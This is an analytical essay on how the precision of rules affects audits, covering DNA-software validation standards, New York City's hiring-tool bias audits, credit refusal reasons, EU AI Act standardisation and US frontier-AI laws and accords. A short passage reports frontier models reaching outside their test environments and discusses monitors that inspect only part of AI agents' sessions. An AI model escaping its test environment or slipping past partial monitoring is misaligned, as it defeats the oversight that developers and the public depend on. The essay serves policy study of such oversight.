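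The dates limit the conclusions further. Three of the audits came before ASB 018, New York's 2021 report doesn't mention it, and only Maryland's claims compliance. The study therefore can't show that vague wording made anybody's testing worse, but it does show that laboratories could have complied without changing their practices or gaming the standard. A state register, the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*, adds a little support. When a Texas public safety laboratory adopted ASB 018 in 2023, the only provisions it hadn't yet implemented concerned documentation.

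Weak validation reports don't establish that the software is unreliable. *Internal Validation of STRmix (TM)* (2018) pooled data from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of three to six people, far more than any single laboratory tested. But a judge can't learn from pooled results how well one laboratory's analysts use the software, which is what internal validation is meant to show.

### The case for flexible wording

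The drafters deliberately chose flexible wording. When a commenter asked for a minimum number of samples, the AAFS Standards Board replied that the right number depends on the DNA test, the laboratory's settings and the kinds of sample. A laboratory might test a few four-person mixtures, decide it can't interpret them reliably and stop testing, while one that plans to use such mixtures in court needs to test many more. When asked for more detailed tests, including tests on mixtures from relatives, the board called further requirements "overly proscriptive".

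These are good reasons not to set one number for everybody. But the same commenter had suggested instead specifying how a laboratory must determine that it has tested enough. That would have met the board's objection, but the published standard doesn't include it. Another commenter asked how much variation between runs was acceptable, and wanted the board to restore an earlier draft's wording that made precision studies the basis for deciding this. The board marked the comment as accepted, yet under the published text, the studies need only show what range of values to expect.

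One commenter also predicted the main finding of Jin and colleagues, warning that laboratories could meet the standard with "wholly inadequate" studies. The board replied, "Non-actionable comment. No specifics provided."

In a later round, in November 2018, the AAFS Standards Board changed "should" to "shall" in the provision on misjudging the number of contributors. The next verb was still "consider", so the change made a vague duty compulsory. The board refused to apply the standard to earlier validations and only advises laboratories to review them. In the last round, a supporter warned that the remaining omissions could affect reliability. The AAFS Standards Board (2019) rejected the warning, saying it had already dealt with the matter.

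Laboratories make a similar case for flexibility. SWGDAM's *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, a draft by a working group of forensic scientists that advises the FBI, accepts that laboratories' methods will differ and that no validation can cover every situation. But it recommends that laboratories identify the features, such as the number of contributors, that make a profile unsuitable for the software. A standard could require this and still let each laboratory choose its own experiments. The AAFS Standards Board still lists the 2020 first edition of ASB 018 as the published version.

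### Three recommendations for people who write standards

Jin and colleagues first recommend that drafters state the outcome they want at each stage of an audit, then check whether the requirements would produce it. If the aim is to set boundaries on use, the standard must make each laboratory commit to an error rate that its results could fail to meet, though the standard needn't specify that rate.

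They also recommend stating who must do what, the minimum that counts as doing it, and any steps that other requirements depend on. Earlier researchers had asked for similar precision about which systems New York's hiring law covers. For ASB 018, it could mean requiring a laboratory's own analysts to estimate the number of contributors in the error tests, and requiring the laboratory to write down its intended range of samples before choosing any.

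Their last recommendation is to design standards with people other than the intended users, such as defence lawyers and independent DNA experts, because users have an interest in flexibility. The board's records suggest that inviting comments isn't enough. Commenters raised the fairness of trials, asked for tests on relatives and objected to the missing sample sizes, but the board decided which objections to accept. Outsiders would probably also need a say in that decision.

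## Do precise rules make audits better? Hiring tools and credit decisions

ASB 018 let each laboratory decide how much testing was enough. Two American laws on automated decisions specify more in advance. New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes the calculation an auditor must perform on a hiring tool, and federal credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. Each law replaces a broad aim, such as fair hiring, with something an auditor can look for, and neither requires systems to be "explainable".

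### A bias audit with a set formula

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers and employment agencies there may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

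For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor first works out each group's *selection rate*, the share of its members that the tool moves forward. The *impact ratio* compares these rates:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a hiring tool selects 30 of 100 Black applicants and 45 of 100 white applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is the ratio of the two selection rates, 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 0.67. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from federal employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women and for combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

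Anyone who has the four counts can redo the calculation. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found that in some of the published tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who had applied. Readers of the European platform audits had no comparable way to catch an auditor's mistake.

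An auditor can report a hiring tool's impact ratio with great confidence, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.67 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Whether the gap is unlawful depends on anti-discrimination law, which other agencies enforce. Some of the press missed this, and one headline said companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

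### One tool, several ratios

The formula needs data, and the rules leave auditors many choices about it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city leaves it largely to auditors how they get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. The table applies some of the choices and problems that Gerchick and colleagues describe to the invented tool above:

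| What the auditor does or faces | Ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|
| Uses white applicants as the benchmark | 0.67 |
| Uses a group of three people, two of whom the tool selected, as the benchmark | 0.45 |
| Has 50 more applicants of unknown race, who are all Black and all rejected | 0.44 |
| Has the same 50 applicants, who are all Black and all selected | 1.19 |
| Replaces real applicants with invented ones whose scores are random | About 1 |

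The benchmark should be the simplest of these, since the rule defines it as the most selected group. No ratio should then exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Most of these came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, which combined data in a way that sometimes made another group the benchmark. In another audit, the auditor seems to have ignored groups that made up less than 2% of the data when choosing the benchmark, but still reported a ratio for one of them. The city lets auditors leave such small groups out of the results, so audits often omit Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

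Missing data matters more. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question, as in the table. In that case, 70% of the true ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share would be 28%.

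Auditors may use test data when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one case the auditor drew the scores from a random number generator. Random scores tend to give every group a similar rate, so such an audit provides no information about the tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same product. An employer can therefore publish an audit containing little or none of its own hiring data, and JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington separately posted reports containing identical results.

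The rule's use of the median is a further weakness, because an auditor can follow the rule exactly and still miss a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. One auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave excellent results. Others described people in the trade who guessed applicants' race from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

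Honest auditors also had trouble getting data. The law binds employers, but the software vendor often holds the data, and several interviewees said that vendors or their non-disclosure agreements had prevented them from seeing it.

BABL AI, the firm behind Lam and colleagues' audit criteria, goes beyond the law's requirements by stating whether a tool passed. Gerchick and colleagues found that it had passed tools when race or sex was unknown for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. That may be partly because employers don't want to publish failed audits.

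### The employer decides whether the law applies

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, an open-ended standard. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed the phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

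This is more precise, but it is also easy to avoid. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, the interview 30% and the CV 30% needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, it no longer does, although the software is the same and few candidates would notice the difference. This is an unusually simple example of what McBarnet calls creative compliance. Outsiders also cannot see the weights, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge the employer's view of them.

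The boundary was the main point of dispute when the department wrote its rules. In the last round of consultation, which drew 46 comments, campaigners asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry asked the department to keep the test, and it did. Interviewees who knew the drafting process told Groves and colleagues that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

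The effect shows up in *Null Compliance*, for which Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students at Cornell University to search employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour each. The searches took place in autumn 2023 and covered 391 employers:

| | Employers | Published an audit report | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
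| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can tell whether the 373 employers with no published audit report broke the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be withholding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

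The sample consists largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Some reports were probably posted but too well hidden to find, and hidden reports do little to serve the law's purpose of informing job seekers.

Employers also have a reason to withhold unfavourable results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination, and the lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines, which total at most $547,500 for a single violation that lasts all year. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Of the 386 ratios in the reports that the Cornell study found, only nine were below 0.8, although people in the industry thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic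 areas. These findings are consistent with selective publication but don't prove it.

The results look worse in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, where 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and one below 0.8 is enough for the audit to count.

By contrast, some employers did more than the law required. One told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using hiring tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others did the same even without enforcement. Calfee and Craswell's model allows for both reactions.

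### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

Two inspectors who apply a precise rule to the same documents should agree. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, tested this in a December 2025 report on the department's enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17.

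The formula is probably not to blame. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists problems with audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, most of which don't involve the arithmetic. The department's reviewers also hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so they may not have been checking the same things. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement, but their account matches the law firm's.

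The Comptroller's 17 findings are potential violations, and the department declined to investigate them in full. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Such evidence would have been hard to find given null compliance, especially because the department relied mainly on complaints. When staff from the Comptroller's office called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

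The department accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It rejected the recommendation most likely to reduce null compliance, which was to look proactively for employers that might be ignoring the law.

Enforcement may still get tougher. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive and sophisticated work from the department, which has a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission and more money and staff. That forecast is about the department's work in general. More inspectors could check the published audits properly, but to reach employers that publish nothing, they would have to ask each one how it weighs its tool's scores.

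### Specific reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers, sets the detailed requirements. A lender that turns down a consumer must either give its reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to state that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

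The regulation comes with sample forms on which the lender can tick reasons from a list, such as "length of employment", "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report". A lender whose usual reasons aren't on the list is supposed to add them. The bureau's official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help anyone. It also says that if a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system scored, and that the lender can't leave out a principal reason just because the applicant might find it puzzling.

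Two circulars then applied this to complex models. In 2022 the bureau said that a lender must give accurate, specific reasons even if it doesn't understand its own model or the algorithm makes the reasons hard to identify. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest item on the sample form isn't enough. If a model marks applicants down for their profession, giving "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as the reason would probably be unlawful. If a model relies on where people shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender may have to say what kind of shop or purchase counted against them.

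The circulars support an audit finding less strongly than the regulation does. They explained existing law and never bound lenders by themselves, and in May 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. An auditor should confirm that either circular is still in force before basing a finding on it. The duty to give specific and principal reasons doesn't depend on the circulars, because it is in Regulation B itself.

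### What the auditor can check

Unlike Local Law 144, federal credit law doesn't require lenders to hire an independent auditor, but a lender's own staff, an outside firm or a bank examiner can all audit against it. Compared with a bare duty to be "explainable", Regulation B answers most of the questions an auditor would have to start with:

| Question | "Explainable" | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
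| Which decisions need an explanation? | Open | Every refusal of consumer credit |
| What must it contain? | Open | The specific, principal reasons |
| What clearly fails? | Open | "You did not reach our minimum score", or a factor the model never scored |
| How should the lender pick the reasons? | Open | By one of two published methods, or any with similar results |

Credit differs most from hiring in the first row. Lenders must keep records of applications, so an auditor can list all the refusals, draw a sample and check for the letters. The Cornell students had no such list of employers, so they could count compliance but not breaches.

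The last row leaves more room than it seems to. Under one method in the commentary, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Under the other, it compares them with the average for all applicants. With invented figures, and a letter that gives two reasons:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
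|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 32 | 35 |
| Income | 15 | 25 | 27 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 12 | 24 |

By the first method, the biggest shortfalls are in payment history (12 points) and income (10), while by the second they are in payment history (15) and length of credit history (14). Both letters are lawful. An auditor can recalculate either one and say whether the lender applied its chosen method correctly, and the uncertainty is far smaller than it would be with no method. But the commentary's methods suit a scorecard that adds up points. If a model's factors interact, the lender has to choose among the scoring techniques described earlier, and the auditor has to judge whether the results are similar enough.

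The reasons can also be little more than a formality. Under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter may give only "length of residence" as a reason. The applicant can probably guess that they moved too recently, but they would not know what to do about "number of recent inquiries" without knowing how many are too many. An applicant in CK's position could use the Court of Justice's ruling to demand the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, which a four-line American letter would probably not provide.

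Regulation B doesn't require anyone to rerun the model, so a lender that sends refusal letters on time but gives the wrong reasons could still pass a document check. Outsiders can't test the reasons because the letters go to private individuals, and nobody can collect them the way Gerchick and colleagues collected bias audits.

### What precision buys and what it costs

Precise rules help mainly by making findings possible to compare and repeat. Six researchers could combine the work of 11 audit firms into one data set, recalculate it and show where it went wrong. Chapman could do little more with the platform audits than compare their definitions, since each platform had supplied its own. The Comptroller could contradict the department because both were looking at the same published documents, which the law requires and which must contain certain figures. Many of the failings described here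 are known only because the rule was clear enough for others to check.

It matters a good deal which parts of a law are precise. The city specified the measurement but let employers decide whether the law applied to them. Federal credit law covers every refusal but gives lenders some choice in how they pick the reasons. The credit rule seems better for an auditor, because a lender that chooses its method still has to produce a letter that somebody can test, while an employer that declares itself out of scope produces nothing.

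Wright and colleagues would therefore base the hiring law's coverage on what a tool does, so that it applies to any system that turns candidates' data into a score or a ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. That would remove the incentive to shift a few percentage points from one criterion to another. It would also require audits of tools that barely affect who gets hired. Diver expects this kind of over-inclusion from transparent rules, but the tradeoff seems worthwhile here.

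The narrow scope of precise rules is harder to fix. An impact ratio of 0.95 is no evidence that a tool treats older or disabled candidates fairly, or that it can tell a good candidate from a bad one. Lam and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that shows candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact the people on the first. A selection rate that ignores page order would miss its effect on who gets contacted. Employers also don't have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, so a candidate who wants to avoid a tool with a ratio of 0.7 can't find out whether the people who would otherwise read their application do any better.

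## Who is writing the missing definitions for high-risk and frontier AI?

The hiring and credit rules defined at least part of the test before anyone had to comply. European lawmakers left "sufficiently transparent" undefined for high-risk systems and expected technical committees to define it, but those committees are late. In the United States, several states have let the developers of the most capable models write the documents that others will use to judge them.

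### How a European standard gains legal force

Since the 1980s, EU legislators have written broad requirements for products, and the European Commission has asked standards bodies to supply the detail. For the AI Act, it asked CEN, whose members are national standards bodies, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. Their joint committee on AI is JTC 21.

A JTC 21 standard has no special status until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, providers who follow it then gain a *presumption of conformity*. For example, if a firm selling a credit-scoring model follows a cited standard on transparency, a regulator must presume that the model meets the Article 13 requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence otherwise. A firm that ignores the standard can still comply, but it has to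 justify its own test.

JTC 21's experts write a draft, and national bodies comment and vote on it in an "enquiry". The experts revise the text, and the Commission decides whether to cite the published version. According to the Just Security article *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, the standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline, and the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties because of the delay. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products, on 2 August 2028.

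The draft standard that matters most for explainability has been hard to track. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, describes Part 1 of an "AI trustworthiness framework" as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, Part 1 covered only logging, in the draft that national bodies received for enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Transparency seemed to have moved to Part 3, because in March ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026) gave that part's subject as "transparency and human oversight". But DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's listing for the September draft, gives the title as "Human oversight", and its summary doesn't mention transparency. The committee may have moved transparency again or kept some of it under another heading. Either way, auditors have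 no finished European test for "sufficiently transparent".

Standards on other subjects are further along. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) also went out for enquiry in May. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that an international logging standard had reached its final draft, though neither it nor its European counterpart was finished. Logging is probably easier to agree on, because a committee can list the events a system must record without deciding what a loan officer should understand.

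### Who sits on the committee

National standards bodies vote in CEN and CENELEC and send the experts who draft the standards. Most of these experts are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which favours large companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted worked for companies or consultancies. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the range of experts on the committee and the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC. The complainant had met Commission officials about both issues in January 2025.

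Trade unions and consumer groups can take part, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes a newsletter to help them follow the work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says the proposal to postpone the duties should not significantly affect JTC 21. A postponement would give companies more time to prepare but would not change who writes the standards.

### Most providers will assess themselves

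Most high-risk systems would not require an outside auditor even if the harmonised standard were precise. For nearly all the uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, hiring and education, the provider does its own conformity assessment. It checks its quality management and technical documentation, confirms that both match the system, and then signs a declaration of conformity. Under ISO's auditing handbook, this would be a first-party audit.

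Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the main exception to self-assessment among the listed uses. Their providers need a *notified body*, an outside certifier approved by a national authority, unless they have followed harmonised standards, in which case they may assess their systems themselves. AI in medical devices and other regulated products goes through those products' existing checks, which often involve a notified body. According to the Act's recitals, self-assessment is suitable for other uses in an initial phase because certifiers have little experience with this kind of risk.

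Where there is no harmonised standard, a provider has to describe in its technical documentation how it met each requirement. Just Security expects that documentation to end up defining the law in practice, because the first courts to hear a case will have little else to refer to. Large online platforms have to publish audits that reveal many of their definitions, but the lender's software supplier doesn't, so outsiders would have little chance to object to how it interprets "sufficiently transparent".

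### Engineers and value choices

Critics object that technical committees end up deciding questions that belong to elected lawmakers. Just Security gives the example of a government agency that uses AI to look for benefit fraud when no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations. With invented figures, suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent and the agency can choose between two settings:

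| Setting | Frauds caught | Honest families wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 1,980 |
| Loose | 800 | 4,950 |

Engineers can measure all four numbers, but deciding whether catching another 200 frauds justifies suspecting another 2,970 honest families requires a value judgment. A committee that writes an acceptable error rate into a standard makes that judgment for everyone. Wrongful suspicion has already harmed families in the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm on childcare benefits and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, many of them from immigrant backgrounds.

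The usual reply is that legislators don't know enough to write the tests. A parliament that fixed an error rate for every use of AI would get many of them wrong and take years to correct them, which Diver calls misspecification. Just Security partly agrees, finding that few people know both law, where people think in terms of rights and responsibility, and engineering, where they think in terms of how systems fail. But it also says that industry members of standards groups have an incentive to keep specifications loose, and that the groups often lack the money for the task. Legislators' lack of knowledge explains why they delegate the work, but it doesn't justify delegating all of it to people with a stake in the result.

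Public bodies have written workable definitions before. In 1978, US agencies issued guidelines on employee selection that specified how to compare pass rates, including the four-fifths rule, and how to show that a test predicts job performance. Leaving everything to later regulations can also go badly. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act left its main terms for a government department to define, and it died in 2025 after critics complained that they couldn't evaluate rules that hadn't been written yet.

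A reasonable division of labor would be for engineers to write the test methods and a public authority to choose the pass marks. The AI Act allows this, since the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver. The Commission would then have to defend the pass marks in public, which no member of JTC 21 has to do.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

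In the meantime, companies that want something to show customers often turn to ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 international standard for AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures. Before awarding a certificate, an outside certifier confirms that the organisation assesses the risks of its AI, considers the effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Certificates normally last three years, with a lighter check every year.

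The organisation chooses what the certificate covers, which may be one product line. It also reviews an annex of controls and justifies any it leaves out. One control concerns the information that users of an AI system need, but the organisation determines what that information is. The credit-model firm could therefore decide, through a well-documented process, that loan officers need only a score and a two-page manual. The certifier might question the process, but the standard sets no level of understanding that the officers must reach.

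So the certificate is fair evidence that somebody at the firm is responsible for AI risk and that the firm keeps records, but it is no evidence that a particular model is accurate or its explanations faithful. It also gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the Commission hasn't cited the standard and JTC 21 took on a separate quality management standard for the Act's purposes.

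### American states let developers write the framework

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions and requirements as nearly identical.

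All three center on a document that the developer writes. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains the fullest recent version of this duty and lists ten topics. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one, including the thresholds it uses to decide that a model is dangerous, the safeguards it applies and the security of its model weights. It must then comply with what it has written.

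None of the ten topics comes with a minimum. A developer has to define a threshold for dangerous capabilities but may set it wherever it likes. The state laws on frontier AI give exact figures for who is covered but hardly any for what counts as safe, the reverse of New York City's hiring law. The legislators come closest to a general duty in the statements of purpose. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both include a statement that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", the same phrase Kotowski and colleagues use for an open-ended standard.

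| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Signed September 2026 |
| Main criterion | The developer's framework | The developer's framework | The developer's framework and the act's reporting duties | Whether controls work "as intended" |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year | Yes, with an auditor "or evaluator" |
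| Who could fill the gaps | Courts | A state office with power to make rules | Auditors, then courts | The companies |
| Largest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | None |

In California, an official can check online that a framework exists, covers all ten topics and comes with a report for each new model. Checking whether the developer follows the framework requires internal records, which the state would probably see only after a whistleblower's complaint or an investigation. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, also lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe the redaction and keep the original for five years.

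New York's legislators dropped a third-party audit that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. But they gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Of the bodies involved in the three states, that office seems best placed to specify what a threshold or an adequate safeguard must look like. If it doesn't do so, a New York framework will leave these terms as open as a California one does.

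### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes its yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two laws, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls it a move towards independent verification. The audit does add some verification, because the auditor can see unredacted documents and can catch a developer that has ignored its own framework. But the act requires the auditor to check only whether the developer has complied, and a developer can comply by setting a very high threshold for danger and sticking to it.

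The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and list any "material deviations", but the act defines neither term. Suppose a framework contains 40 commitments and the developer broke one by releasing a model two weeks before finishing its biological weapons tests. The developer kept 97.5% of its commitments but may have broken the most important one. Two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether it substantially complied, and both reports would satisfy the act.

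The auditor must work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to audits of financial statements. The separate rules for reporting on other matters require suitable criteria, as the IAASB's do. An accounting firm might therefore hesitate over a framework full of undefined words, while a technical firm with no such professional rules might not.

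The rules on who may audit leave gaps as well:

- **Competence.** The firm needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Read literally, a firm qualifies if it has hired such people before, even if none of them works on this audit.
- **Independence.** Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Shares clearly count. It is less clear whether a large consulting contract does. The DSA is more exact here, since it bars auditors who have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous year.
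- **Access.** The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job. The text doesn't mention interviews with staff, or settle whether "materials" includes the model itself. The developer may forbid copying and restrict note-taking.

The Illinois General Assembly also gave state officials less access than the auditor. The developer sends the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General a redacted report, and the same redactions apply when they ask for access. The public records section exempts any unredacted report they hold from disclosure, so legislators seem to have expected them to obtain one, but the audit section gives them no clear right to it. The European Commission, by contrast, receives the full platform audits.

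The fines give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, although auditors need them to be precise. A developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and failing to comply with its own framework counts as a violation. A promise to halt training in defined circumstances creates a duty the developer could breach, while a promise to "consider appropriate measures" hardly does. The incentive may be weak, since the first fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

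### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. It followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached outside their test environments. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) argues in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord makes industry self-regulation Washington's official response to those failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord and called it only a start.

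The frontier AI safety accord asks companies to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside "auditor or evaluator" assess it, and send the reports to an independent committee of the board. Under the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the outsider assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended. If it designs a monitor to examine a tenth of its AI agents' sessions, and the monitor does so, the monitor is operating as intended, and the assessment does not cover the other nine-tenths.

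"Auditor or evaluator" also covers two kinds of work. An evaluator might measure how well a model writes malicious code and never look at the company's controls, although the accord's wording should rule that out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different rigour. Desai runs an audit firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications. The firm also awarded Anthropic its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The criticism still holds because it rests on the accord's wording.

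The accord's commitment on hacking is easier to test. Companies commit to ensuring that their models don't hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways", and an incident like those of the summer would be clear evidence of failure. An auditor would only need to learn of the incident, which depends on the company's logs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. That may be the accord's most important clause, because the state laws refer to such practices without listing any. In Illinois, a developer's framework must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and auditors must also follow "best practices". If the six companies are the first to write any down, they will have helped define what the laws regulating them require. Federal legislation could change this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great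 American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on independent verification, but it is not law.

### One company's commitments, sorted

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, is among the oldest and most detailed of these frameworks. The table sorts some commitments in version 2.2, from May 2025, by whether an outsider with access to the company could check them.

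| Commitment | Evidence | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission an outside review of the main procedures about once a year | The contract and the report | Yes |
| Get the board's approval for changes to the policy | Minutes | Yes |
| Give staff an anonymous way to report breaches | The channel and its records | Yes |
| Test a model fully after a fourfold gain in effective compute, an estimate that also counts better algorithms | Training records and test dates | Yes, once both sides agree on how to make the estimate |
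| Strengthen safeguards when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons | Trials and expert opinion | Not until someone decides how much help is significant |
| Make the model robust to persistent attempts at misuse | Results from people paid to attack it | Not until someone decides how persistent |
| Keep risk acceptable while stronger safeguards are unfinished | The company's own judgement | No |

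The checkable commitments concern who does what and when, while the others concern whether the model is safe enough, which the public would most want to know. Anthropic's plan for its yearly review likewise asked the reviewer to check whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. The plan accurately described what a reviewer could do with the text.

Even with the uncheckable commitments, an auditor can ask for the company's reasoning about biological weapons, compare it with the test results and report any conclusion the results don't support. But the auditor can't declare a breach, because the company can always answer that it set the threshold elsewhere.

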